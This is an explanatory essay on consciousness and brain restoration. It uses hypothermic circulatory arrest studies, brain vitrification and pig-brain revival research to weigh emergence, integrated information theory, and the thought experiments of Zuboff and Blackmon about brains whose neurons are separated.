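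Reductionists avoid the problem by identifying the pain with the brain state, so that there is only one cause. Many defenders of weak emergence reply instead that a mental state has some of the causal powers of the brain state that realises it, and no others. A thirsty person who reaches for a glass would still have done so if a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, so her thirst explains the movement without competing with her neurons as a cause. A strong emergentist who believes that pain is something over and above its realiser cannot give this reply.

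Another strong emergentist reply comes from the philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong, who deny that emergence is instantaneous. On their account, the brain state causes the experience a moment later, which makes the chain from P to M to P* possible. This answers Kim's argument directly, but it raises a problem for the rebuilt brain. If earlier experiences also help to cause later ones, a brain that restarts with no experience may not continue as the original would have, even if its neurons are in exactly the same state.

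More commonly, strong emergentists deny that every physical event has a purely physical cause, and hold that consciousness makes neurons do things they would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is consistent with physics, because the basic equations take forces as inputs without specifying which forces exist. However, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin found "not a scintilla of evidence" for any new force in complex systems, whereas physicists discovered the weak nuclear interaction through its effects. Bedau describes strongly emergent powers as "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that their defenders kept citing the same few papers, most of them about 25 years old.

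The thought experiment suggests a test, at least in principle. Scientists could study each neuron alone and in small groups, predict how the whole brain should behave, and compare the prediction with a working brain. If neurons in the whole brain fired differently from the prediction, and no overlooked chemical or electrical influence explained the difference, that would be evidence that the whole has a new power. A successful prediction would count against the view that consciousness affects how neurons fire. It would not count against Chalmers's position, because he distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour and claims only that consciousness is an emergent quality. The test doesn't require reassembling a brain, since an intact one would serve as well for the comparison.

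### What rival views predict

The rival views disagree about what consciousness is, but most of them give the same answer about an exact rebuild.

| View | What consciousness is | Does it return? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reductive physicalism | A physical process in the brain | Yes, because the process has returned |
| Strong emergence | A new property that arises from certain brain states by a law of nature | Yes, if the law depends only on the brain's present state |
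| Dualism with linking laws | Something non-physical that laws of nature tie to the brain | Yes, on the same condition |
| Panpsychism | A combination of simpler forms of consciousness in the brain's basic constituents | Yes, if the brain's organisation is what combines them |
| Dualism with an independent soul | A soul that can exist without the brain | Perhaps, depending on whether the soul comes back |

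Chalmers's position belongs in both the second and third rows, because he treats experience as non-physical and also as arising from brains according to laws of nature.

Panpsychists, unusually, reject or at least qualify the argument's first premise. They believe the basic constituents of matter have some very simple form of consciousness, or something close to it. Part of the appeal is that consciousness then doesn't have to appear from nowhere once matter reaches a certain complexity. But a panpsychist can't treat a person's consciousness as a plain sum of what the parts have, because the scattered neurons contain the same constituents as the working brain and would have the same sum. So arrangement or connection has to matter for panpsychists too, and they need to explain how a large number of small experiences could combine into one person's.

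A successful reassembly would therefore count only against the predictions that the soul would leave for good or that consciousness could not survive an interruption.

A failure would be more informative, but scientists would first have to suspect mistakes in the rebuilding. Among 100 trillion synapses, an error rate of one in a million would leave 100 million wrong. If repeated checks found no error and the neurons still did not resume their normal activity, scientists would look for a physical condition they had failed to restore, and they would probably be right to look for a long time before considering anything else. If the neurons became active, but in ways that departed from everything known about neurons, the case for a new power of the whole, or for a missing soul that normally acts on the brain, would become much stronger.

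Physicalism would be damaged most if the rebuilt brain had no experience even though every neuron behaved exactly as before. The patient would still sit up, ask for water and complain of a headache, so the scientists would record the failure as a success.

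## Power and the restarting of a stopped brain

A rebuilt brain stays inactive until its blood supply returns, just as a rebuilt television stays dark until someone plugs it in. The unplugged television can still show a picture, in the sense that it would show one if it had power and a signal.

Some mental states are like the television's ability to show a picture, and others are like the picture itself. A woman in dreamless sleep still knows that Paris is the capital of France and believes that her train leaves at nine, although she is thinking about neither. She would give the right answers if someone woke her. A toothache is different, because it is hard to see how she could have one all night without feeling it. Memories and beliefs might therefore last in the structure of an inactive brain, whereas experience seems to require brain activity.

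The review *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* reports a common suggestion that memories are stored in the connections between neurons and the lasting strengths of synapses, and possibly also in chemical changes to neurons' DNA. All of these could outlast a pause in firing. One way to test the idea is to stop a brain's activity, restart it and find out what the person remembers.

### Why a warm brain cannot simply be unplugged

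A television can still work after ten years unplugged, but a warm brain starts to decay within minutes of losing power. Pepperell (2018) reports in *Consciousness as a physical process caused by the organization of energy* that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Neurons use much of that energy to pump charged particles across their membranes, even when they aren't firing. If the pumps stop for long, the cells swell and begin to die.

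When the heart suddenly stops, consciousness and measurable brain activity disappear within 30 seconds, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*. The paper adds that it is unclear how long blood flow must stop before recovery becomes impossible. The limit is widely thought to be about six minutes, but *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice*, a paper that defends preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them, cites experiments in which animals recovered after much longer. In 1976, Peter Safar showed that dogs could recover from 12 minutes of cardiac arrest without neurological damage. In a later experiment, electrical activity returned in half of the cats whose brains had gone without blood for an hour. Of 15 cats that received intensive care, six breathed unaided again, and one lived for a year with almost normal brain function. Six minutes is evidently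 not a sharp limit, although few of these 15 cats recovered well.

Some of the damage happens when the blood comes back, particularly after more than about 20 minutes without it. Restoring the power can therefore harm a brain, while plugging in a television normally does no damage. The thought experiment avoids both problems by assuming that nobody harms the cells. This is a much bigger assumption for a brain than for a television, because the scattered brain cells would need either a constant supply of energy or some way of not needing it.

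### Patients whose brains go silent

Cold reduces the brain's need for energy. Surgeons who repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation completely. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool the anaesthetised patient, usually to below 20 °C, then stop the blood flow, do the repair, restart the flow and rewarm the patient. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the safe limit for the brain without blood flow.

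In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) monitored 109 such patients with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up the combined electrical activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. At an average of 24.4 °C, the EEG alternated between bursts of activity and silence. At an average of 17.8 °C, it fell silent. Patients varied a great deal, and only 60 per cent had a silent EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. Only a temperature below 12.5 °C or more than 50 minutes of cooling reliably silenced the EEG.

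In a companion paper, Stecker and colleagues report that the brain's responses to nerve stimulation returned first during rewarming, followed by bursts of spontaneous activity and finally a continuous EEG. This was not the reverse of the order in which activity had disappeared. For each degree warmer a patient had to be before the EEG became continuous, the risk of neurological problems afterwards rose by a factor of about 1.56.

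Most patients seem to wake with their memories and abilities largely intact. Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to 45 patients with mentally demanding jobs, of whom 29 replied. Their circulation had stopped for 27.4 minutes on average. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", the patients rated themselves 3.01 on average and their relatives, usually a spouse, rated them 3.00. Patients who had similar surgery without having their circulation stopped gave almost the same answers. People who had fared badly may have been less likely to reply, and a questionnaire can miss small losses, but a spouse would surely notice the loss of decades of memories.

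Formal tests do find cognitive losses. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, tested 170 patients four weeks after the arrest and found a deficit in about 40 per cent. A deficit meant a fall in scores of at least one standard deviation in any of five areas, a criterion that some people would meet through ordinary variation. All the patients had an arrest, so the study can't separate the effects of the arrest from those of the surgery. The surgeons also kept some blood flowing to the brain during the arrest, so these patients' brains are poorer examples of a brain without power.

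CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* summarises a smaller study that did include a comparison group. Afterwards, 11 of the 29 patients who had circulatory arrest had deficits (38 per cent), as did 13 of the 33 who did not (39 per cent). Much of the harm therefore probably comes from heart surgery in general.

A silent EEG doesn't mean that the brain has stopped completely. It is more like a television on standby than an unplugged one. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, reviewed 40 studies and found that researchers often defined silence as activity below two microvolts for two or three minutes. Scattered neurons could fire without reaching that level at the scalp. Metabolism also continues. According to *Antenatal and Perioperative Mechanisms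 of Global Neurological Injury in Congenital Heart Disease*, the cold brain keeps using oxygen for about the first 20 minutes of circulatory arrest, then relies increasingly on reactions that don't need oxygen, and eventually runs out of energy.

Even so, these patients are good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on uninterrupted large-scale activity, but much weaker evidence about experience. Everyone in these studies had a general anaesthetic, so if the patients experienced nothing, the drugs may have been responsible rather than the electrical silence. The patients may also have had experiences they don't remember.

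Researchers have looked for signs of awareness during the arrest. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones to patients during surgery. None of the 35 they later interviewed remembered hearing them. When asked to name three fruits, three patients gave the right ones, which Ross and colleagues consider a possible sign of unconscious learning. But apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits many people would think of, and there was no comparison group who hadn't heard the words. Three of the nine patients with usable EEGs had slow waves during the arrest, of a kind common in deep sleep. Mauduit, Anselmi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest for Aortic Surgery Trigger Near-Death Experience?*, interviewed 101 patients, 67 of whom underwent an arrest, and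 none remembered anything from the period of unconsciousness. The average temperature during the arrest was 23.7 °C and nobody monitored the patients' EEGs, so many of their brains may not have been electrically silent.

### Turning brain tissue to glass

The patients' memories could have survived because some molecular process kept going in the cold. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) stopped such processes too, though in mouse tissue rather than a whole living animal.

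Ordinary freezing destroys many synaptic connections because ice crystals form in the tissue. Vitrification avoids this by replacing much of the water with solvents, so that the liquid sets as a glass instead of crystallising. German and colleagues used slices of brain about a third of a millimetre thick that contained the hippocampus, the region whose removal left the patient H.M. struggling to form new memories. They added the solvents in steps, because a sudden change in concentration makes cells shrink or swell. They then placed the slices on a copper cylinder at −196 °C, which cooled them at an estimated 130 °C per second. The team stored the slices for between ten minutes and seven days, first in liquid nitrogen and then in a freezer at −150 °C. Rewarming also had to be fast to prevent ice from forming, and afterwards the team washed the solvents out in steps.

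German and colleagues then measured how much oxygen the tissue used and how its synapses behaved. They were especially interested in long-term potentiation, in which a burst of strong stimulation makes a synapse respond more strongly for an hour or more. Neuroscientists widely regard it as a basis of learning. The table gives the size of the response about an hour after the burst as a percentage of its size before.

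| Measurement | Untreated slices | Vitrified slices | Slices cut from vitrified whole brains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resting oxygen use (picomoles per minute) | 173 | 131 | 138 |
| Spare capacity to use oxygen (same units) | 73 | 51 | 58 |
| Potentiation at synapses within the hippocampus | 158% | 138% | Not reported |
| Potentiation at synapses where signals enter from the cortex | 125% | 148% | 125% |

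Resting oxygen use fell by about a quarter, but apparently not because of the cold. Slices that went through the same solvents without cooling below −10 °C used 135 picomoles per minute, almost the same as the vitrified ones. The difference between 158 and 138 per cent in the third row was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction.

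There were other signs of damage. One type of neuron needed more current to fire, and some synapses responded less to the strongest stimulation. But spontaneous synaptic events were as frequent as in untreated slices. The neurons had resumed signalling without anyone having to record what each one was doing before the shutdown and restore that activity. If whole brains behave the same way, the scientists in the thought experiment could restart a brain without restoring the exact activity it had when they stopped it.

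Whole brains were much harder to preserve. The team had to deliver the solvents through the blood vessels, and water left the brain faster than the solvents could enter. The first brains shrank to less than half their normal mass and gave no synaptic response. Alternating the solvents with a watery solution limited the loss to about 30 per cent. German and colleagues stored these brains inside the skull at −140 °C for one to eight days, rewarmed them and sliced them for testing. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The team left the failures out of the analysis and acknowledges that the results may therefore show the best case.

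No vitrified brain worked as a whole afterwards, and no mouse woke up. The slices naturally deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours, so longer-term effects are unknown. The experiments also didn't test whether anything a mouse had learned was still there. Long-term potentiation shows that synapses can still change, but they might do so even if earlier memories had been erased. The density of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit was similar in vitrified and untreated slices, which is encouraging. A direct test would be to teach a mouse something, vitrify it, revive it and see whether it remembers, which nobody can yet do. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, acknowledge that reversible preservation is not yet possible in humans either, although some of them work for organisations that pursue it.

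German and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that brain function emerges from brain structure. That seems fair for the functions they measured. No processes ran in the tissue while it was glass, so whatever the synapses needed to work again must have been in its structure and chemistry. Consciousness may depend on structure in the same way, but experiments on slices of hippocampus can't show whether it does.

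### Pig brains hours after death

In 2019, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues tried to restore pig brains that had not been cooled or protected in time. They collected the heads from a food-processing plant and, four hours after death, began using a system called BrainEx to pump an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains at normal body temperature, continuing for six hours. Fewer cells died than in untreated brains, blood vessels responded to drugs, supporting cells produced immune responses, and the tissue used energy again. The commentary *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* notes that the evidence for synaptic activity came from a small number of neurons studied outside the brain.

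The EEG-like recordings from the whole brain stayed flat. Vrselja told Medical News Today that the team never saw the kind of organised activity that accompanies awareness. According to Medical Xpress (2019), they had anaesthetics and cooling ready to stop such activity if it appeared, because everyone had agreed that reviving it would first require clear ethical standards. The experiment was therefore not an attempt to wake the pigs, and the flat recordings don't prove that waking them would have been impossible.

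Later researchers took up the easier problem of keeping a brain going without interruption. In *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) used a machine outside the body to supply pig brains with a pulsing flow of blood.

The cells in the 2019 brains had fuel and were using it, but the brains as a whole were not working. A television would be in a similar state if current were restored to every circuit and the screen stayed dark. Supplying power to the parts is evidently not enough to produce the organised activity of a waking brain.

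### Consciousness as organised energy

Pepperell thinks consciousness depends on how the brain organises its use of energy, since the total amount is a poor guide to whether someone is conscious. In deep sleep, when people often experience nothing, the brain uses about 85 per cent as much energy as when awake. Some patients with brain injuries show minimal consciousness at only 42 per cent of the normal level.

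The organisation of brain activity is a better guide to consciousness. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and use an EEG to record how the disturbance spreads. They convert the recording into a string of ones and zeros and measure how far a computer can compress it. In a conscious person, the response is widespread and varied, so it compresses poorly. In deep sleep or under many anaesthetics, it stays local or follows a simple, repetitive pattern. The researchers describe this as a measure of information, but Pepperell points out that the EEG detects voltages. On his reading, they have measured how complex the flow of energy is.

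Pepperell thinks the organisation has to include loops, in which activity in one region affects another and comes back to affect the first. His example is a video camera pointed at a television screen that shows the camera's own output. The screen first shows a tunnel and then breaks into elaborate, shifting patterns. He suggests that something similar, but far more complex, happens in the brain. If so, a rebuilt brain would become conscious when activity began to circulate in it, and a vitrified brain would have no experience.

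This fits the evidence, but so do most theories that say consciousness depends on complex brain activity. Everything a brain does involves energy, so calling that activity organised energy adds little unless it leads to a different prediction. Pepperell also believes there is something it is like for a rope to be under tension, although he denies that ropes are conscious. He infers this from the fact that human experience is a physical process, but even if one kind of physical process has an inner side, it doesn't follow that they all do. Without that inference, he has no explanation of why loops of energy should feel like anything.

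### Whether a silent cortex could be conscious

Activity plays a much smaller role in integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, begin with features they believe every experience has, such as being unified, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another in such a way that the whole cannot be divided without loss.

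The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the system into parts that makes the least difference to how its states constrain its past and future. Φ is the size of that difference. Two televisions side by side in a shop have a combined Φ of zero, because separating them makes no difference. Tononi and Koch use this to explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness although it holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Its small modules work largely independently, whereas regions of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, constantly affect one another.

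Neurons can contribute without firing, because what counts is how the parts *could* affect one another. Suppose a neuron fires whenever its inputs detect a face. If it is silent, its inputs probably didn't detect a face a moment ago, and the neurons it connects to are less likely to react as if they had. Tononi and Koch compare this to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story whose failure to bark was a clue. They conclude that a cortex could have experiences even if most of its main neurons were nearly silent. By the same reasoning, a completely silent cortex could be conscious, as long as its neurons were ready to fire.

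Holmes could have learned nothing from the dog's silence if someone had drugged the dog beforehand. Similarly, Tononi and Koch hold that silent neurons stop contributing to consciousness if a drug makes them unable to fire, even though they are just as silent as before. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a brain without power is conscious. The table applies both theories to several conditions, some of which neither paper discusses.

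| Condition of the brain | Are neurons firing? | Could they respond normally to one another? | Conscious on Pepperell's account? | Conscious on integrated information theory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In deep, dreamless sleep | Yes | Only in a limited way | No | Very little, if at all |
| Powered and intact, but silent | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Silenced by a drug that blocks firing | No | No | No | No |
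| Vitrified | No | No | No | No |

The two theories differ on the state in the third row, which a rebuilt brain might pass through as it restarts. Its blood has returned and its neurons have recharged, but none has fired yet. On Pepperell's account, experience cannot begin before the first organised activity, whereas on integrated information theory it may already have begun.

The magnetic-pulse experiments can't settle this. They show that consciousness goes with a brain's capacity to respond in complex ways, and Tononi and Koch count this in favour of their theory, which inspired the measure. But the conscious people in those experiments also had plenty of ongoing activity, so the results fit Pepperell's account equally well. Pepperell takes integrated information theory to be about patterns of firing, so he suggests it could serve as a theory of how the brain organises energy. This overlooks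 the silent cortex, which has no firing to organise.

Tononi and Koch acknowledge that their list of the essential features of experience may be incorrect or incomplete, and that nobody has shown that the physical requirements they draw from it are the only possible ones. In practice, nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic system, so nobody can check whether a silent human cortex would have a high value. The theory also implies that a circuit of just a light sensor and a memory element has a tiny amount of experience. Tononi and Koch accept this and compare it to the heat that remains in matter one degree above absolute zero, but others may think it counts against the theory.

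Another objection is that exactly the same neurons could stay silent for an hour in two brains, yet one brain would be conscious and the other not, only because their neurons would have responded differently if stimulated. A defender can reply that the brains do differ physically, since a drug has blocked the neurons in one of them. But that difference affects nothing that happens during the hour, and it is odd for it to determine whether anyone is having an experience. The same disagreement arises over replay, where someone forces the neurons to repeat recorded activity.

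The prediction is also very hard to test. Someone with a silent cortex couldn't report an experience, because speaking requires neurons to fire, and she couldn't remember it later unless something in her brain had changed at the time. Tononi and Koch suggest that some meditators approach the silent state when they reach awareness without content, but a meditator who can describe it afterwards must have had enough activity to form a memory.

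A more direct experiment would use a drug to block neurons that are silent in an awake person. If the theory is right, her experience should change. But if those neurons would have stayed silent anyway, blocking them doesn't affect any other neuron, including the ones that control her speech. She would therefore say that nothing had changed, even if her experience had.

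## Separating the neurons while keeping their firing pattern

In *The Story of a Brain*, scientists keep a brain's neurons firing in the normal pattern while removing, one by one, the conditions under which neurons normally fire. This reverses the case of a silent brain, which still has its connections but has lost its activity.

The brain comes from a young man whose body is rotting around a healthy nervous system. His scientist friends put it in a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can induce any pattern of firing in it. They all accept what Zuboff calls the neural theory of experience, that the state of a man's nervous system determines whether he has an experience and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience. On either view, if they give the brain the activity it would have had if the man were at a hole in a frozen pond,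 he should have the experience of seeing the pond.

The scientists have already removed one normal condition of seeing a pond: having a body beside it. Whether a mind needs a body is a separate question, but the scientists repeat their reasoning at every later stage. If they can produce the same neural activity without a condition, they conclude that the experience never required it.

### From one bath to billions

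A drunken watchman stumbles, and his arm goes into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The halves would need two months to heal, so a scientist called Bert suggests running a wire from each severed neuron to its old partner. Cassander objects that the halves may need to be close together for a whole-brain experience, and mutters about disrupting an "experiential field". The others reply that the wires will carry the same impulses, so nothing in either half could register the difference.

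Then someone points out that impulses will take slightly longer to cross by wire, so one part of the pattern would lag behind the rest and garble the whole. Unlike Cassander's worry, this objection stops the work. A man with little training in physics proposes radio instead, with an "impulse cartridge" on the cut surface of each half to send and receive impulses. He believes radio waves take no time to travel, and his colleagues correct him.

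Bert next suggests keeping the cartridges and getting rid of the radio. Each cartridge would play a programme of impulses prepared in advance, so that each half received the impulses the other would have sent, at exactly the right moments. No signals would travel between the halves, so none could arrive late, and the halves could be kept in laboratories on opposite sides of town. Cassander now worries about causal connection, because activity in one half no longer causes activity in the other. His colleagues answer, as before, that the neurons could not register whether a live signal or a programme had triggered them.

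The scientists soon ask why the two laboratories should run their programmes at the same time, since one could supply its half of an experience today and the other tomorrow. Cassander wants the programmes to run simultaneously, a condition he calls synchronisation. He also wants to keep the halves facing each other as they did in the skull, which he calls topology. His colleagues ignore both conditions.

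Ten centuries later, people have filled the galaxy and billions of them want to take part. To make room for them, the project has kept dividing the brain until every neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. The attendants assume that the neurons must fire in the right order and at the right times. Their predecessors had dropped this requirement for the two halves, and nobody has argued for bringing it back. The narrator suggests that programming would have become absurd without it.

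Two attendants, both called Spoilar, undermine the project. The first has just replaced his worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type, which nobody minds because a living brain replaces the matter in its cells all the time. Then someone falls against a neighbour's bath and breaks it. The neighbour will miss a firing due in five minutes, so he asks to take charge of Spoilar's neuron for a later firing. Spoilar suggests instead that his neuron could do the firing in five minutes as well, since it is of the same type as the lost one. Position doesn't matter, so it can fire where it is, once for the neighbour and later for himself. But then one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others of that type by firing repeatedly. And if a neuron can't register that it is repeating itself, or the order of its firings, a single firing of each type would be enough for every possible experience.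 Neurons in ordinary heads fire anyway, so the project has no purpose.

The second Spoilar reaches the same conclusion without giving up the timing. He connects his neuron into a chain of others and finds that it can take part in both the chain's pattern and the programme's at once. After saboteurs kill many of the neurons around him, he looks at the people bending over the damaged equipment. Each person's head contains billions of neurons, with perhaps millions of every type firing at any moment, so all the firing that the experience needs is already happening inside those heads.

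### How far apart neurons could be

The characters give up causal connection only because they think delay leaves them no choice, but optical fibre could carry the signals quickly enough. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel along 5 centimetres of axon, the long fibre through which a neuron sends its spikes, light could cross 2,000 kilometres in the same time, roughly the distance from Paris to Athens. It would need only about 50 billionths of a second to cross a ten-metre laboratory and about a twentieth of a millisecond to cross ten kilometres of town, whereas a single spike lasts about a millisecond.

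Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, also argues, without giving figures, that a long fibre-optic link could keep pace with a short natural one because nerve signals are so slow. The neurotransmitter wouldn't have to travel the distance, since whenever a neuron released some, a device at the far end could release the same amount from its own store.

At the speed in this example, someone could make every distance in the brain 40 million times longer and still deliver each signal on time. The brain would then be about 6,000 kilometres across, a little smaller than Mars. The real limit would be lower, because some axons are faster and the equipment at each end would take time to work. But distance alone need not break the live connection between neurons, so Bert did not need his programmes.

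Delay does become a problem if the neurons are spread across a solar system. Light takes more than five minutes to travel from Venus to Mars even at their closest. Signals would arrive far too late to have their normal effects, unless someone could slow everything else by the same factor, including the chemistry inside each neuron. It might also become unclear whether the distant parts were one mind or several. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a system, modelled on a science fiction novel, that is neither clearly one spatially distributed mind nor clearly a group of individuals who communicate.

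Lloyd uses a delay to attack the identity theory, the view that a sensation is a brain event. He imagines a surgeon who removes the neurons whose firing is supposed to be the pain of a pricked finger and keeps them alive in a test tube. Their signals reach the patient's brain through a box that delays them by thirty seconds. The surgeon then stimulates the neurons. Lloyd argues that if the pain is the firing in the tube, it occurs thirty seconds before it becomes part of the patient's mind. He finds this absurd, because a pain in someone's mind must be there when it occurs.

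This works only if the pain is an event in that small piece of tissue. An identity theorist could say instead that the pain is a larger process that includes those neurons' effects on the rest of the brain. The pain would then begin when the signals arrive, and the tissue in the tube would feel nothing by itself. So Lloyd has a good argument against locating experience in an isolated patch of brain, but not against experience in a brain whose widely separated parts still exchange signals promptly.

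### Where Zuboff's argument could go wrong

The ending is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument against some assumptions that derives something unacceptable from them. In outline:

1. The right neural activity is enough for an experience.
2. It makes no difference to the experience whether the neurons are close together, cause one another to fire, or keep their positions and identities. On the first Spoilar's version, timing makes no difference either.
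3. Neurons of every type are firing in people's heads all the time.
4. So every possible experience is already occurring, whatever else the world contains.
5. So nobody's experiences are evidence that brains exist or work as neuroscientists believe.
6. But that evidence was the reason for accepting the first assumption.

This isn't a strict contradiction, because the neural theory could still be true even though nobody could have a good reason to believe it. Both Spoilars conclude that Cassander must have been right to some extent, but readers never learn which of his conditions the two should restore.

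A dualist might reject the first assumption, but most people will look for the mistake in the second. The scientists defend it each time by asking how the neurons would know. Only what reaches a neuron can affect it, so hardly anything about a brain's organisation affects any one cell. If having no effect on any one cell made a condition inessential, the entire organisation would be inessential, which is roughly what the first Spoilar discovers.

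Closeness seems the easiest condition to give up. With Bert's wires in place and only realistically small delays, each half still affects the other as it always did, so Cassander would need some reason to believe in his experiential field. Timing is much harder to give up. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who included Zuboff's story in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), ask whether the same reasoning would make books unnecessary, since a printer could print the alphabet once, or perhaps a single dot, and never need to print anything else. They also imagine a man who says he owns an exact replica of Michelangelo's *David* and shows visitors a block of marble, explaining that he hasn't unpacked it yet.

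These comparisons are good replies to the first Spoilar, who throws away order and timing. They help less with causal connection, because the letters in a novel have to come in the right order but no letter causes the next one.

Dennett and Hofstadter also think that Zuboff makes the cartridges sound too simple. They imagine that strikes close every television station and IBM posts viewers "impulse cartridges", each programmed with ten channels of news, weather and soap opera. Television signals are only impulses, but someone still has to make the programmes. Bert's cartridge for the left hemisphere must likewise contain everything the right hemisphere would have sent, and someone has to work that out or record it from a brain whose halves still affect each other. The causal connection has moved to the preparation of the programme. Whether a connection at that stage is enough is a question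 about replay, and Dennett and Hofstadter claim only "glancing blows" against the argument.

Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, later defended a kind of functionalism in which the mind depends on the causal pattern of the brain's parts. He imagines replacing one hemisphere with an empty shell that sends the other random impulses, which happen to be the right ones. He thinks the shell would have no experience, and the remaining hemisphere would wrongly take everything to be normal. By this reasoning, Bert's programmed cartridges might have produced two half-brains that each took itself for the whole.

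Yet Zuboff doesn't require a live connection everywhere. He thinks that if a lucky shell replaced only the visual cortex, the person's visual experience would stay the same, because the functions that respond to vision, such as speech and movement, would carry on unchanged. But if a shell replaced the whole brain, there would be no mind, even if the shell happened to move the body exactly as a person would, because no functions would be left inside.

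### Blackmon's de-integrated brain

Blackmon's version isolates causal connection. He starts with a brain in its normal state and moves one neuron, k, a few inches or miles away, with a link that keeps signals to and from its neighbours on time. Then he cuts the link, and a master computer sends k and its neighbours the impulses they would have received, each through its own filament. The computer takes no input from the neurons. It can be as simple as the cylinder of a music box, since it only has to deliver fixed signals at fixed times.

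Blackmon then extends the arrangement to every neuron. In this "de-integrated brain", each neuron fires exactly as before, but none makes another fire, just as the bulbs of a theatre sign don't light one another. The brain keeps the right pattern of activation, meaning which neurons fire and when, but lacks the spread of activation, in which neurons make one another fire by passing signals. Does it have the experience that the intact brain would have had?

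If the answer is yes, a mind's parts could stretch from Mars to Venus and drift past one another like gas particles. Blackmon thinks some people will already find this absurd, but he considers another consequence much worse. Suppose the computer has a spare neuron and fires it in step with k. The original collection has the right pattern, and so does the collection with the spare in place of k. If the pattern is enough, each collection has the experience, even though the two share all but one of their neurons.

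If each of ten neurons has one spare, a complete collection contains either the original or the spare in each of the ten positions, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible collections. All of them share the same firing pattern, so ten extra cells turn one mind into 1,024. Twenty spares would give more than a million collections, and 300 would give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

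The computer isn't really necessary. Blackmon argues that unless k is doing something very unusual, neurons in other people and animals will be firing in just the same way for some period, and each of them completes another collection. If an artificial neuron would serve as well, the collections needn't consist entirely of living cells.

However, the matches with other people's neurons would often be brief. Suppose k fires ten times in a second and timing matters to the nearest millisecond. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place ten spikes among a thousand milliseconds, but only about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons in all the human brains on Earth. If the spikes fell at random, there would probably be no exact match anywhere. With five spikes there are only about 8 × 10¹² ways, so there could be millions of matches. Longer experiences would usually need collections that switched from one neuron to another.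 Zuboff's characters would allow this, but a more cautious defender of the pattern view might not.

Blackmon doesn't regard this as a refutation, because nothing in it is contradictory, no scientific test could show that the scattered collections have no experiences, and the alternatives may be just as strange.

### Overlapping minds in an ordinary brain

Some overlap arises even if nobody takes the brain apart. The philosopher Peter Unger's *The Mental Problems of the Many* starts with the example of a cloud. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. The same is true of the particles in a person. Segal's *Materialism and Mental Manyism* sets out the resulting argument. If a person is a collection of particles, a great many other collections differ from it by only a few particles. It would be arbitrary for just one of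 these to be conscious, so there are many conscious beings where there seemed to be one.

One can say that the word "cloud" is vague and that any way of making it precise picks out exactly one cloud. Segal doubts that this works for consciousness, because there seem to be no borderline cases between having some experience and having none. Segal finds the multitude of minds too absurd to accept and treats the argument as a serious problem for the view that people are material objects. If every such being counted morally, a kidney should go to the patient with the larger surface area, because that would save more conscious beings.

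*Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* offers a different way of counting, on which two overlapping subjects can share a single stream of consciousness, so that the experience of one is nothing in addition to the other's. This is plausible for two collections that differ by a particle at the edge, but less so for Blackmon's spares. If every neuron had a spare, the originals and the spares would have no cell in common, and it is hard to see what would make their experience a single stream. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* goes further and argues that we may be able to count subjects in whole numbers only because of an accident of typical vertebrate biology.

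According to integrated information theory, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. The theory doesn't need this rule for a de-integrated brain, which has a Φ of zero because its neurons have no effect on one another. For connected systems, however, Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that the rule makes a system's consciousness depend merely on how its Φ compares with that of the systems it overlaps. An exact duplicate of part of a conscious brain region, receiving the same impulses from a simple device, could be conscious while the original part is not, only because the original belongs to a larger system with a higher Φ.

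Blackmon therefore came to accept that conscious things can overlap. A brain and each of its halves could all be conscious, just as they all have a temperature, and we needn't choose only one of them. He also appeals to the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time before surgery. One patient, whose left hemisphere was asleep, looked at objects and felt as if every word was on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon infers that the part of the brain that noticed this loss was already conscious before it happened.

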